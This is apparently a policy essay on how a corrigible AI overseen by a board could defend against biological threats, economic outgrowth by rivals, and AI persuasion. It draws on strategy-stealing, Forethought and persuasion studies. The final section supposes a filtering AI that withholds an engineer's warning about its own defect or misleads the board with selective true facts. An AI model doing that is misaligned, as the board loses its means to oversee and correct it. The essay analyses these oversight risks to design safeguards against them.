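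In its later model reports, Anthropic (2026) treats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 had trouble producing original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that non-experts didn't notice.

These classifications are partly precautionary. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes even the lower threshold, and a company can treat a model as dangerous without having seen a novice succeed with it. The higher threshold depends heavily on expert judgment, which may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI is also trying tests that are closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model must predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments, and another that measures how much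 of a simulated laboratory procedure a model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent one from scratch or replace the biological supply chain. If so, AI mainly increases the number of capable attackers, and defenses against known viruses remain the most important ones. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The board should take the threat of more human attackers seriously now and prepare for an AI that needs less human help.

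### Denial or physical protection

A protective AI could try to control who can make pathogens, which requires surveillance and authority over other people. It could instead physically protect people from infection, which requires factories, warehouses and money.

The board would probably want both screening and physical protection, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30,000 people could make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. That averages three releases a year. If screening reduces access a hundredfold, the chance of a release falls to about 3% a year, still above a limit of 1%. If physical protection also contains nine out of ten releases, the yearly chance of an uncontained outbreak falls to 0.3%. With physical protection alone, it would be about 26%.

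More thorough denial is also more intrusive. To close every gap, the board's AI would need to see DNA orders, equipment purchases and the questions scientists ask other AI systems. Esvelt also wants intelligence agencies to monitor contacts between people with the relevant skills and groups that welcome mass death. An AI with all this information and the power to act on it could track dissidents just as easily, or use its list of dangerous sequences to choose a weapon.

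Narrower tools can provide some of the benefit. The screening system Esvelt describes encrypts each order before it leaves the customer's machine, so whoever runs the system can check the order without learning what the customer is making. A neutral foundation would run it, and the board's AI would not need access. AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests and block users. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could have supported biological weapons, as Gounder (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. But refusals can be inconsistent. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days, although most models' average scores stayed about the same over a month of testing.

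Physical protection works without identifying the attacker and also protects against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Much of it is a shared defense, so other people have reasons to pay for it. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, and expects employers to install effective lamps to reduce sick leave. This is why supporters of defensive acceleration, the proposal to speed up protective technologies, often begin with biology. The AI might only need to design better equipment and help the government buy it.

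Stockpiles still give power to whoever controls them. In an epidemic, whoever decides which hospitals and police forces receive respirators can decide who is able to keep working. The board could leave distribution to health agencies, spread the stock among many warehouses and publish the order of priority in advance. Its AI would then need inventory data from each warehouse, but not control over the stock.

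Physical protection should be the larger investment, because it gives the AI less control over other people and doesn't fail the first time somebody evades a check. But it isn't ready yet, and equipping a country could take years, while governments can require DNA screening much sooner. Esvelt proposes delaying attackers while building the means to detect and contain an outbreak. Emergency surveillance could become permanent, so any law that grants it should expire unless the legislature votes to renew it. Respirators and lamps can't replace restrictions on mirror bacteria, so those restrictions would have to last longer.

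## Economic competition and whether a proportional share is enough

A rival can leave the board helpless by becoming much richer than it, without interfering with its computers or its members. Some ways of doing this are crimes. A thief can empty the board's accounts, and a company that runs the local power grid can threaten to cut the supply unless the board drops an investigation. Other ways are usually legal. A rival can outbid the board for chips, electricity and engineers, or buy the firms that supply them. It can also outgrow the board, increasing its wealth faster for so long that the board's holdings hardly matter.

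Defenses work better against the crimes than against fair competition. Courts can order a thief to return the money and can punish extortion, and savings and a store of fuel let the board survive a supply cut. Courts and reserves don't stop a rival that pays a fair price for everything it buys. Against that rival, either the board's side has to grow as well or the government has to limit the rival's growth.

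Whether outgrowing the board counts as an attack depends on whether success is measured by the money a rival takes from the board or by the fall in the board's share of all resources. A rival that outgrows the board takes none of its money but can reduce the board's share to nearly zero.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In a 2019 post on strategy-stealing, Christiano considered a world where humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. He hoped that humans would end up with at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. This depends on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people don't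 yet know what they will want to do with it.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips might start by buying land and building power plants. An AI overseen by a board can do the same on the board's behalf, and the two strategies differ only in what the owner eventually does with the land. If this holds in general, a protective AI only needs to keep its overseers' share of resources from shrinking, and doesn't need to dominate its rivals.

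The mathematical argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In these games, all players choose their actions at the same time, and a rule that treats every player alike divides one unit of resources among them. Suppose an unaligned AI is one of 100 players. Each of the 99 humans can use the same strategy as the AI, including any randomness in it. By symmetry, each player then expects an equal share, 1%, so the humans together expect 99%. If the AI controls ten players who coordinate, the humans can form nine groups of ten that coordinate in the same way, and together they expect 90%.

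The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who choose the less popular color share the prize equally. If all five choose the same color, they all share it. A rival that controls two players has one choose red and the other blue. If the remaining three all choose red, the rival's blue player wins everything. If they split two to one, one of them shares the prize with one of the rival's players. The majority controls 60% of the players but can't get more than half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that coalitions with nearly two thirds of the players can be limited to half the prize in the same way.

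A minority has no useful guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number, and those who named the most popular one divide the prize. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority that secretly agrees on one at random expects at least 99.9% of the prize, because an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. The board controls a tiny fraction of the world's resources, so it can rely on a proportional share only as part of a much larger coalition of governments, companies and citizens.

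Taylor's proof also requires the majority to know the rival's strategy, though not the moves it will make. She saw a difficulty with this requirement, because good moves depend on circumstances. For example, a plan to buy the mine next to one's own factory is useless to somebody who has no factory. The majority would have to copy how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how anyone could infer that from the rival's behavior.

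Christiano answered a similar worry by saying that the humans' AI would search for good strategies by whatever method its rival had used, rather than watch the rival and copy it. A critic in the comments compared this to a duel in which the winning strategy is to shoot first, so a gunfighter who learns it from his opponent learns it too late. Another commenter replied that either gunfighter could have shot first, and that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist.

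The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the board much. A board that only wants to protect itself won't attack an innocent neighbor to make sure of striking first, so only its rivals can use that strategy. The critic claimed that a hostile group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win today because attack is so easy. He gave no calculation, but if the figure is even roughly right, a 99% share offers little safety.

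### Where the assumption fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment failure the most important. If people can build powerful AI but can't make it pursue their goals, building one helps only those who happen to share its goals. The board's AI is assumed to be corrigible, so the failures that matter here are those that corrigibility wouldn't prevent.

One problem is that humans are fragile. A rival AI can threaten to release a pathogen or ruin farmland without endangering itself, although its dependence on chip factories and power plants may be just as great a weakness. Protecting people also takes resources, and the rival doesn't have that burden. If the board's coalition holds 60% of all resources and uses a quarter of them to keep people alive, it has 45% left to compete with the rival's 40%.

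Persuasion creates a similar weakness. If the board's AI does what the board wants, a rival can try to change what the board wants and leave the AI alone. The board could protect itself by refusing to talk to outsiders, but then it could hardly do its job.

A small minority can also threaten to destroy what everybody values. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of resources demand an even split and threaten to destroy the world if they don't get it. The other 99% can't make the same threat because they want the world to survive. They keep 50% if they give in and 99% if they refuse and the minority doesn't carry out its threat, so refusing is better on average as long as the chance of destruction is below about 49%. Giving in would also encourage more threats. But no government would be comfortable running a 40% risk of destruction, and it would be safer to take away the minority's means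 of destruction, which requires inspectors and police. Taylor's proof doesn't cover this problem because its players always divide a fixed total.

A reckless rival has another advantage, because it may use a profitable technology that could cause a catastrophe while more careful competitors avoid it. Christiano thought this was a smaller problem, since it seems much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. Few people want to kill everyone, but he didn't think they were rare enough for accidents to be the bigger danger. He added that new technology could change this.

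Finally, people want things other than influence. If the unaligned AI spends its whole 1% on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it, the AI accounts for about 9% of the total effort. Christiano considered this a one-time gain for the AI, which the majority might recover by taxing those who save. That holds if people set aside part of their wealth for the long run and never touch it, but their share shrinks every year if they keep spending part of their income on other things.

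Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on, as long as one examines the ways it could fail. Some readers thought his list of possible failures showed that the assumption was mostly false. He also observed that a large coalition doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad.

That is a good answer if the coalition holds 99% of resources and can agree on what to stop. It is less convincing if the coalition holds 60% and its members trade with the rival. It also changes the kind of power the board needs, because stopping other people requires surveillance and force, while keeping a share requires money and competent investment.

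### Dai's objection and Christiano's reply

Wei Dai argued in the same thread that strategy-stealing conflicts with corrigibility. People often misjudge which resources will matter later, and an AI that respects their short-term wishes will act on those mistakes, while its rival can plan decades ahead without asking anyone. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see the opponent gaining better positions but be unable to stop it without handing every move to an AI that plays only to win.

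Christiano replied that he had in mind a user who tells an AI to make money and to keep the user in control of the business and its profits, rather than one who orders it to start a car company because such companies are supposed to be profitable. The broader instruction leaves the AI free to plan as cleverly as any rival. If the board came to believe that its rivals were gathering more useful resources, it would want its AI to gather the same ones. The AI should therefore act on what the board would want on reflection.

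Dai suspected that "short-term preferences" was being used in two senses. Christiano's examples were narrow, such as scheduling an appointment, when he argued that his kind of AI was safe, but as broad as acquiring influence when he argued that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described steps in training an AI, and that the AI people finally used would be more capable. This explains the examples, but the board still can't evaluate the AI's most important economic decisions without help.

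Relying on what users would prefer on reflection revives the earlier worry about an AI that ignores a shutdown order. Christiano allowed that designers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even when users would on reflection prefer otherwise. The board's AI always obeys shutdown orders, so it will sometimes lose ground because the board stopped it when the AI was right.

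How much wealth the board loses by supervising the AI depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose the board's holdings would grow 30% a year without supervision and 28% with it. After ten years the board is about 14% poorer than it could have been, which seems a reasonable loss to accept for control. If wealth doubles every month, a rival gains about 17% on the board in a single week that the AI spends waiting for approval. Dai's objection is therefore fairly weak if growth stays near today's pace, but serious if AI makes growth much faster. In that case, the board would have to approve general plans in advance and use its power to stop the AI only in emergencies.

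### Why growth matters more than the starting share

Suppose the board's coalition holds 60% of all resources and a rival holds 40%. Both earn 30% a year on what they have. The rival reinvests everything, but the coalition spends a third of its earnings on hospitals, pensions and other public services, so its holdings grow by only 20% a year. The rival overtakes it after about five years.

The table also shows an attack's chance of success under the earlier ratio formula, assuming the rival puts everything it has into one attack and the coalition puts everything into defense. As before, a larger *k* means defense is easier.

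| Year | Coalition's share | Attack succeeds if *k* = 10 | Attack succeeds if *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 23% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 12% | 42% | 6.9% |

A larger starting share would only delay the point at which the rival overtakes the coalition. Doubling the coalition's initial holdings would delay it by less than nine years, and even a coalition that started with a 99% share would fall behind after 57 years. If the coalition cut its spending from a third of its earnings to a sixth, its growth would rise to 25% and the rival would overtake it after ten years instead of five.

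The offense-defense balance affects how much the coalition's decline matters. With *k* at 100, the coalition is about as safe after thirty years of decline as it would be on the first day with *k* at 10. But if the board insists on a limit of 1%, even a *k* of 100 meets it for only about five years.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Growth rates may not stay constant. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, considers what happens once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. Forethought calls its conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

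Its illustration uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *bY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *b* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, so the largest economy also grows fastest. Suppose one economy starts with 60 units and grows 3% a year at first, which means that another with 40 units grows 2%. After 30 years they have 600 units and 100, so the larger one produces 86% of the total. Three years later they have 6,000 and about 118, and its share is 98%. The formula stops making sense a few months after that, when it predicts infinite output, but until then the smaller economy has followed exactly the same strategy as the larger one and still lost nearly all of its share.

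Countries that trade grow together, so the size of the trading bloc is what counts. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and couldn't outgrow all the other countries if they traded among themselves. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible for a country that leads in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

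No country makes everything it needs, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader might accept that, because if its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about nineteen months. Members of a winning bloc also have a reason to hesitate, since if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought doubts that this risk would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a split.

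Forethought takes the copying of technology more seriously. Competitors can take apart a robot or train their own AI on the output of someone else's, without repeating the research. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would make the most money by helping, say, German factories build the new machines in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the United States would have to forbid many of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology. It thinks the most likely route is for a group of allies to extend the existing export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also try.

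A commenter on a repost of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that copying the leader's products would be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of ordinary progress. People would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The author replied that followers would use AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing does because the copier starts with clues. The commenter agreed, but only for followers whose AI is about as good as the leader's. They still disagreed about how far behind the second-best AI would be, whether the leader would rent out its best AI, and whether industry would still be growing when the followers caught up.

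They also disagreed about suppliers. Advanced chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so ASML could demand a large part of the leading AI company's profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. The commenter expected the leader to get around this by stealing ASML's data, buying the company, bribing its employees or paying its suppliers to work for the leader instead. If so, a rival would combine legal purchases with crimes, and the board would need to protect its suppliers as well as itself.

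Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, and considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more than half the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before losing that monopoly. The rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion of this capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its stock about nine times. That would take nine months if the stock doubled every month, but nine years if it doubled every year, as Forethought expected soon after AI matches human abilities. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might have improved well beyond that level by then.

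A government would have plenty of time to intervene over nine years, but might not finish even one court case in nine months. The board's AI should therefore track how quickly its rivals' factories can produce more factories. It could learn much about this from electricity use and machinery purchases, without access to any rival's secrets.

### Rivals that want only to grow

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why people with good values might lose out in competition. The first is that competition sometimes hurts everybody, as in an arms race that both sides would rather avoid. Both sides then have a reason to agree on limits, even if agreement is hard to reach. The second is that one side's values sometimes give it an advantage, which it has no reason to give up.

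Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would regret the waste and might agree to slow down, but slowing down would defeat a locust's only goal. A company AI that reinvests every dollar and cares about nothing else would be a much milder case. Carlsmith also lists willingness to lie and steal, lack of reflection, and having no frail humans to protect as possible advantages. The board's AI is designed to have none of these, since it obeys the law, waits for approval and exists to protect people.

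The usual answer is to prevent such agents from being created or from growing too large. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because whoever enforces the limits needs great foresight and control over everyone else, and could end up running a stagnant or totalitarian world. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this prevention. An AI that enforced the limits would need far more power than one that only had to preserve its overseers' share.

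How much locusts need to be restrained depends partly on whether owners can defend what they already have. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80% chance that conflict in space favors defense, and estimated that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith said he often meets people who are confident about this, which seemed to surprise him. The 80% is a guess, since nobody has fought such a war.

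Strong defenses also wouldn't protect a share of resources that nobody owns yet. According to Forethought, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country produced 90% of the world's output when it became possible to collect the rest, it might take 90% of that energy too. Its lead would then last even after other countries had copied all its technology.

### What secure property would change

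If courts could protect every holding perfectly, the coalition in the growth example would have much less to worry about. After thirty years it would hold only 12% of all resources, but it would be 237 times richer than when it began. It could keep paying for hospitals and pensions, and its AI would not need to match the rival's growth to keep the coalition safe.

However, property law protects what people own and does not guarantee what their money will buy. Suppose each year's new chips go to bidders in proportion to their wealth. The coalition would get 60% of them at the start and 12% after thirty years. It would then fall behind in the search for software flaws, because that search requires chips. The board might do better to own computers and power plants than to keep the same wealth in a bank.

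Money could also lose its value if one competitor had much better AI than the rest. The commenter who debated Forethought's article expected such a leader to keep its best AI and sell the second best. Once it had used the proceeds to build robot-run industry, it would no longer need customers, and the cash it had paid out would be nearly worthless. The author objected that money could still buy advanced AI and machines, but this assumes somebody is willing to sell them.

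Secure property also needs an enforcer. A court can order a company to return stolen data because the police will act if it refuses. If the company owns most of the country's factories and runs the software the police use, the order may have no effect. Secure property is therefore another shared defense, and it can make rivals' growth harmless only if it still holds against them after they have grown.

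Unlike private owners, the government that set up the board can tax the rival. A tax of one third on the rival's yearly gains would reduce its growth from 30% to 20% and keep the shares at 60% and 40%. The board's AI would only have to help officials find out what the rival owns and earns, which takes much less power than matching the rival's investments. But the government should impose the tax in the first few years, while it can still make the rival pay. It can't tax a hostile state, so against that kind of rival it would have to rely on faster growth among its allies, limits on what they sell to the rival, and defenses that still work when the attacker is richer.

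## Persuasion and control of information

A rival that can't break into the board's computers or outgrow its allies can still try to change the board's mind. If the rival convinces the board that the defenses are a waste of money, the AI will obey the board's order to switch them off.

An attempt to change the board's mind counts as an attack here if it relies on means the board would reject if it knew about them, such as lies, forged documents or an adviser who secretly works for somebody else. A scientist who shows the board that its air filters don't work is helping it rather than attacking it. Many cases are unclear, such as a lobbyist who mentions only the facts that help her client.

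Rivals have three main targets. They could aim propaganda at millions of voters, who might then elect a government that abolishes the board. They could manipulate the few people in charge, the board's members and their staff. Or they could corrupt the evidence those people rely on, by forging a recording or burying a genuine one under thousands of fakes.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had three weeks to prepare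 and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, but the AI still won, apparently because it could supply much more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

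In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. A pound is a small stake, though, and *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that advice from an AI or a human made no difference to how people said they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity. But the AI and humans in that study were giving advice, while the canvassers and the AI in the fourth experiment were trying to raise money.

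The effects also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, tested what makes a model persuasive by having 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the individual user added less than half a point on average. Training for persuasion mattered more, even for small models. A criminal group could therefore afford a persuasive model, since one that could run on a laptop was as persuasive as a much larger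 commercial model once a second AI chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims seem to have been a side effect of making more claims. Another model became no more persuasive when it was told to invent facts.

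### Whether truth has an advantage

The most hopeful evidence comes from people who already believed something false. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. The first experiment's reduction had not faded two months later. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data, which now cover 748 and 1,346 people, and still report a reduction of about 20%. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

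*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the method works by removing one component at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. An AI told to inform people without trying to persuade them was just as effective, but one told to avoid facts and arguments reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

AI can also persuade people with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and in most of the experiments it was allowed to lie. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily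 be due to chance. The ordinary version was also about equally persuasive in both directions.

Truth had the advantage in some other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

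*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) offers preliminary support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, it compared debaters arguing for and against their own prior positions on subjective questions, and a model's position isn't necessarily true.

**Mass propaganda.** Once people are talking to an AI, true claims have no clear advantage over false ones in changing their beliefs. But a propagandist first has to get people to talk to it, which *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) treats as a separate step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven models outperformed real campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, but voters outside an experiment can close the chat. The propagandist would also have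 to contact voters repeatedly, or shortly before an election, because the effects fade.

False stories about breaking news are a particular concern because few facts are available to refute them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and after the killing of Charlie Kirk. It cautions that these are only two cases and that the method may fail in others.

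**Manipulation of a few people.** An attacker trying to sway a small group may need to change only one vote. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose the board has seven members and opposes a rival's proposal by four votes to three. If each of the four opponents independently had a 48% chance of switching, there would be a 93% chance that at least one did. Real board members would surely be harder to persuade, but even if each opponent had only a 10% chance of switching, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did.

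The board could not rely on noticing false claims in such a conversation. In the 2026 experiments, how much people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

**Forged and flooded evidence.** True accounts have a better chance of being believed here, because real events leave many traces. A hostile state that moves an army also buys fuel and fills railways with troops and equipment, so a forger inventing the move has to fake all of these traces consistently. But a flood of fakes can work without convincing anyone if it keeps the board from finding the genuine evidence in time.

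### What the experiments don't test

None of these experiments tested a forewarned official with an AI adviser of her own. Most participants were members of the public who talked to a stranger for a few minutes and had little to lose by changing their minds. An official would know the subject better and could consult colleagues, and she might lose her job over a mistake. But a rival could spend months befriending her, or combine its arguments with a bribe.

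Some experiments come closer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has people talk to a manipulative AI while the chat window marks the AI's tactics. *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures separately whether people notice manipulation and whether they resist it. The distinction matters because an official may know someone is flattering her and still do what the flatterer wants.

The evidence on forewarning is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect only from 10.9 points to 9.1, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results for short warnings that AI can have motives beyond giving accurate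 information.

### Defenses and their costs

**Provenance marks.** A digital signature lets a reader check who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking signatures works better than trying to recognize fakes when there are many forgeries. Suppose the board receives 100 genuine documents a day, and its AI rejects 95% of forgeries but also 2% of genuine documents. If a rival sends 100 forgeries, about 5% of what reaches the board is fake. If it sends 10,000, about 84% is fake. If the board accepts only files signed by sources it knows, extra unsigned forgeries make no difference, and the rival has to steal a signing key or corrupt a source.

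The drawback is that the board would miss an honest witness who has no recognized signature. Signatures also can't show that a document is true, since a trusted ministry can sign a false report.

Labels that only identify text as AI-generated do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, nearly all of whom believed them, and found no significant effect on persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot moved opinions by 13.1 points with such a label and 12.6 without it. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did reduce its effect. The board should therefore ask who is paying for a message and what they want, even if it knows that an AI wrote it.

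**Independent advisers.** A second AI can check claims and present the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one AI argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges corrected their judgments through these debates, but weaker AI judges did not, so the board shouldn't leave the judging to a weaker AI.

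Advisers can also do harm. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that people tend to go along when an AI in their conversation gives in to a persuader. A rival could therefore try to persuade the adviser before the board. Advisers also take up the board's time and may see its secrets.

**Crowd-sourced notes.** Some social networks let users attach corrections to misleading posts, and display a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This makes it harder for one faction to control the notes. Corrections worked in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' experiments, which is some reason for hope, but those were full conversations with an AI, which are much more thorough than a short note. Notes require almost nothing from the board, but they take time to appear and don't reach private messages to board members.

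Delaying a decision gives the board time to check claims and lets some of the persuasion wear off. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so a month's delay would help but wouldn't be enough alone. Limiting outsiders to short written messages would also reduce the AI's speed advantage. Requiring more votes would help too. If the seven-member board needed six votes to approve the rival's proposal, three of the four opponents would have to switch. Even if each had a 48% chance of switching, the chance of that would be only 28%.

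Delay is dangerous in an emergency, so the board might require it only for decisions that weaken its defenses. Shutting down the AI has to be an exception, because the board must always be able to do that at once. A rival would probably concentrate on getting the board to shut down the AI. The board needs basic defenses that keep running without the AI, so that a mistaken shutdown doesn't leave it helpless.

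The board could refuse all outside contact while it makes a decision, as courts sometimes do with a jury. This stops new messages from rivals, but it also stops true warnings and doesn't protect against a corrupt insider. Isolation may suit a two-day vote, but a board that isolated itself permanently would depend entirely on whoever briefed it.

### When protection becomes control

The board's AI is the obvious candidate to brief the board. It can read everything that arrives, discard the forgeries and summarize the rest. After a year of this, almost everything the board knows about the world might come from its AI. The AI would still obey a shutdown order, but the board would give one only if it learned of a reason to, and the AI would control whether it did.

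An AI instructed to protect a board from manipulation could withhold a warning about itself without being disloyal. Suppose an engineer writes to the board that the AI has a dangerous defect and should be shut down. The AI might see the letter as a rival's attempt to remove the board's best defense, and withhold it in the sincere belief that this was its job. The board would then miss a warning it needed. A defect in the AI's judgment would make this mistake more likely.

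A rule against lying wouldn't solve the problem. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by about two thirds less, but still by 4.6 points, partly by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. An AI could mislead the board in the same way with summaries that contained no false sentence. The board also couldn't rely on its own satisfaction with the AI, because people in the first two experiments rated the arguments of the AI promoting conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the AI refuting them.

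A board can reduce the risk of missing an important message by using several AI advisers from different makers and letting any of them pass a message on. Suppose each of three advisers has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding an important letter. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three withhold it is 0.1%. If they share the same blind spot, perhaps because their makers used similar training data, the chance is still 10%. This arrangement also gives the board more to read, including more forgeries. If each adviser lets through 5% of forgeries, three independent advisers together let through about 14%.

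Models from different makers can behave differently. In the same study's final experiment, the researchers told four models to promote conspiracy theories and let them invent evidence. About 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory instead. This suggests that one maker's choices need not corrupt every adviser, but it doesn't show that the advisers' honest mistakes are independent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also warns that advice from several AIs can create pressure to conform. The advisers should at least write their opinions before seeing one another's, and the board should see where they disagree.

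The board could also inspect the filter. The AI could keep every message it withholds, and human auditors could read a random sample. If it withholds 1,000 messages a week, ten of them wrongly, auditors who read 50 have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of those ten. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 87%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated bias, but if the AI wrongly withholds only the engineer's letter, the auditors have just a 5% chance of finding it. Sampling also exposes the auditors to whatever manipulation the filter was meant to stop.

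The board needs a route outside the AI's control for messages about the AI itself. Engineers could take their concerns to an inspector who has her own human staff and could speak to the board in person. Rivals would try to use this route too, so the inspector would have to check people's identities and evidence. She could still be fooled, but a rival would have to fool her separately.

The board should also be able to switch the filter off, so it needs to be able to work without one. It could practice by spending one day a month with unfiltered messages and human assistants. A filter that ranks and labels messages is easier to give up than one that deletes them, and it gives the AI less control because the board can always read further down the list. The AI might delete only malicious software and files with invalid signatures.

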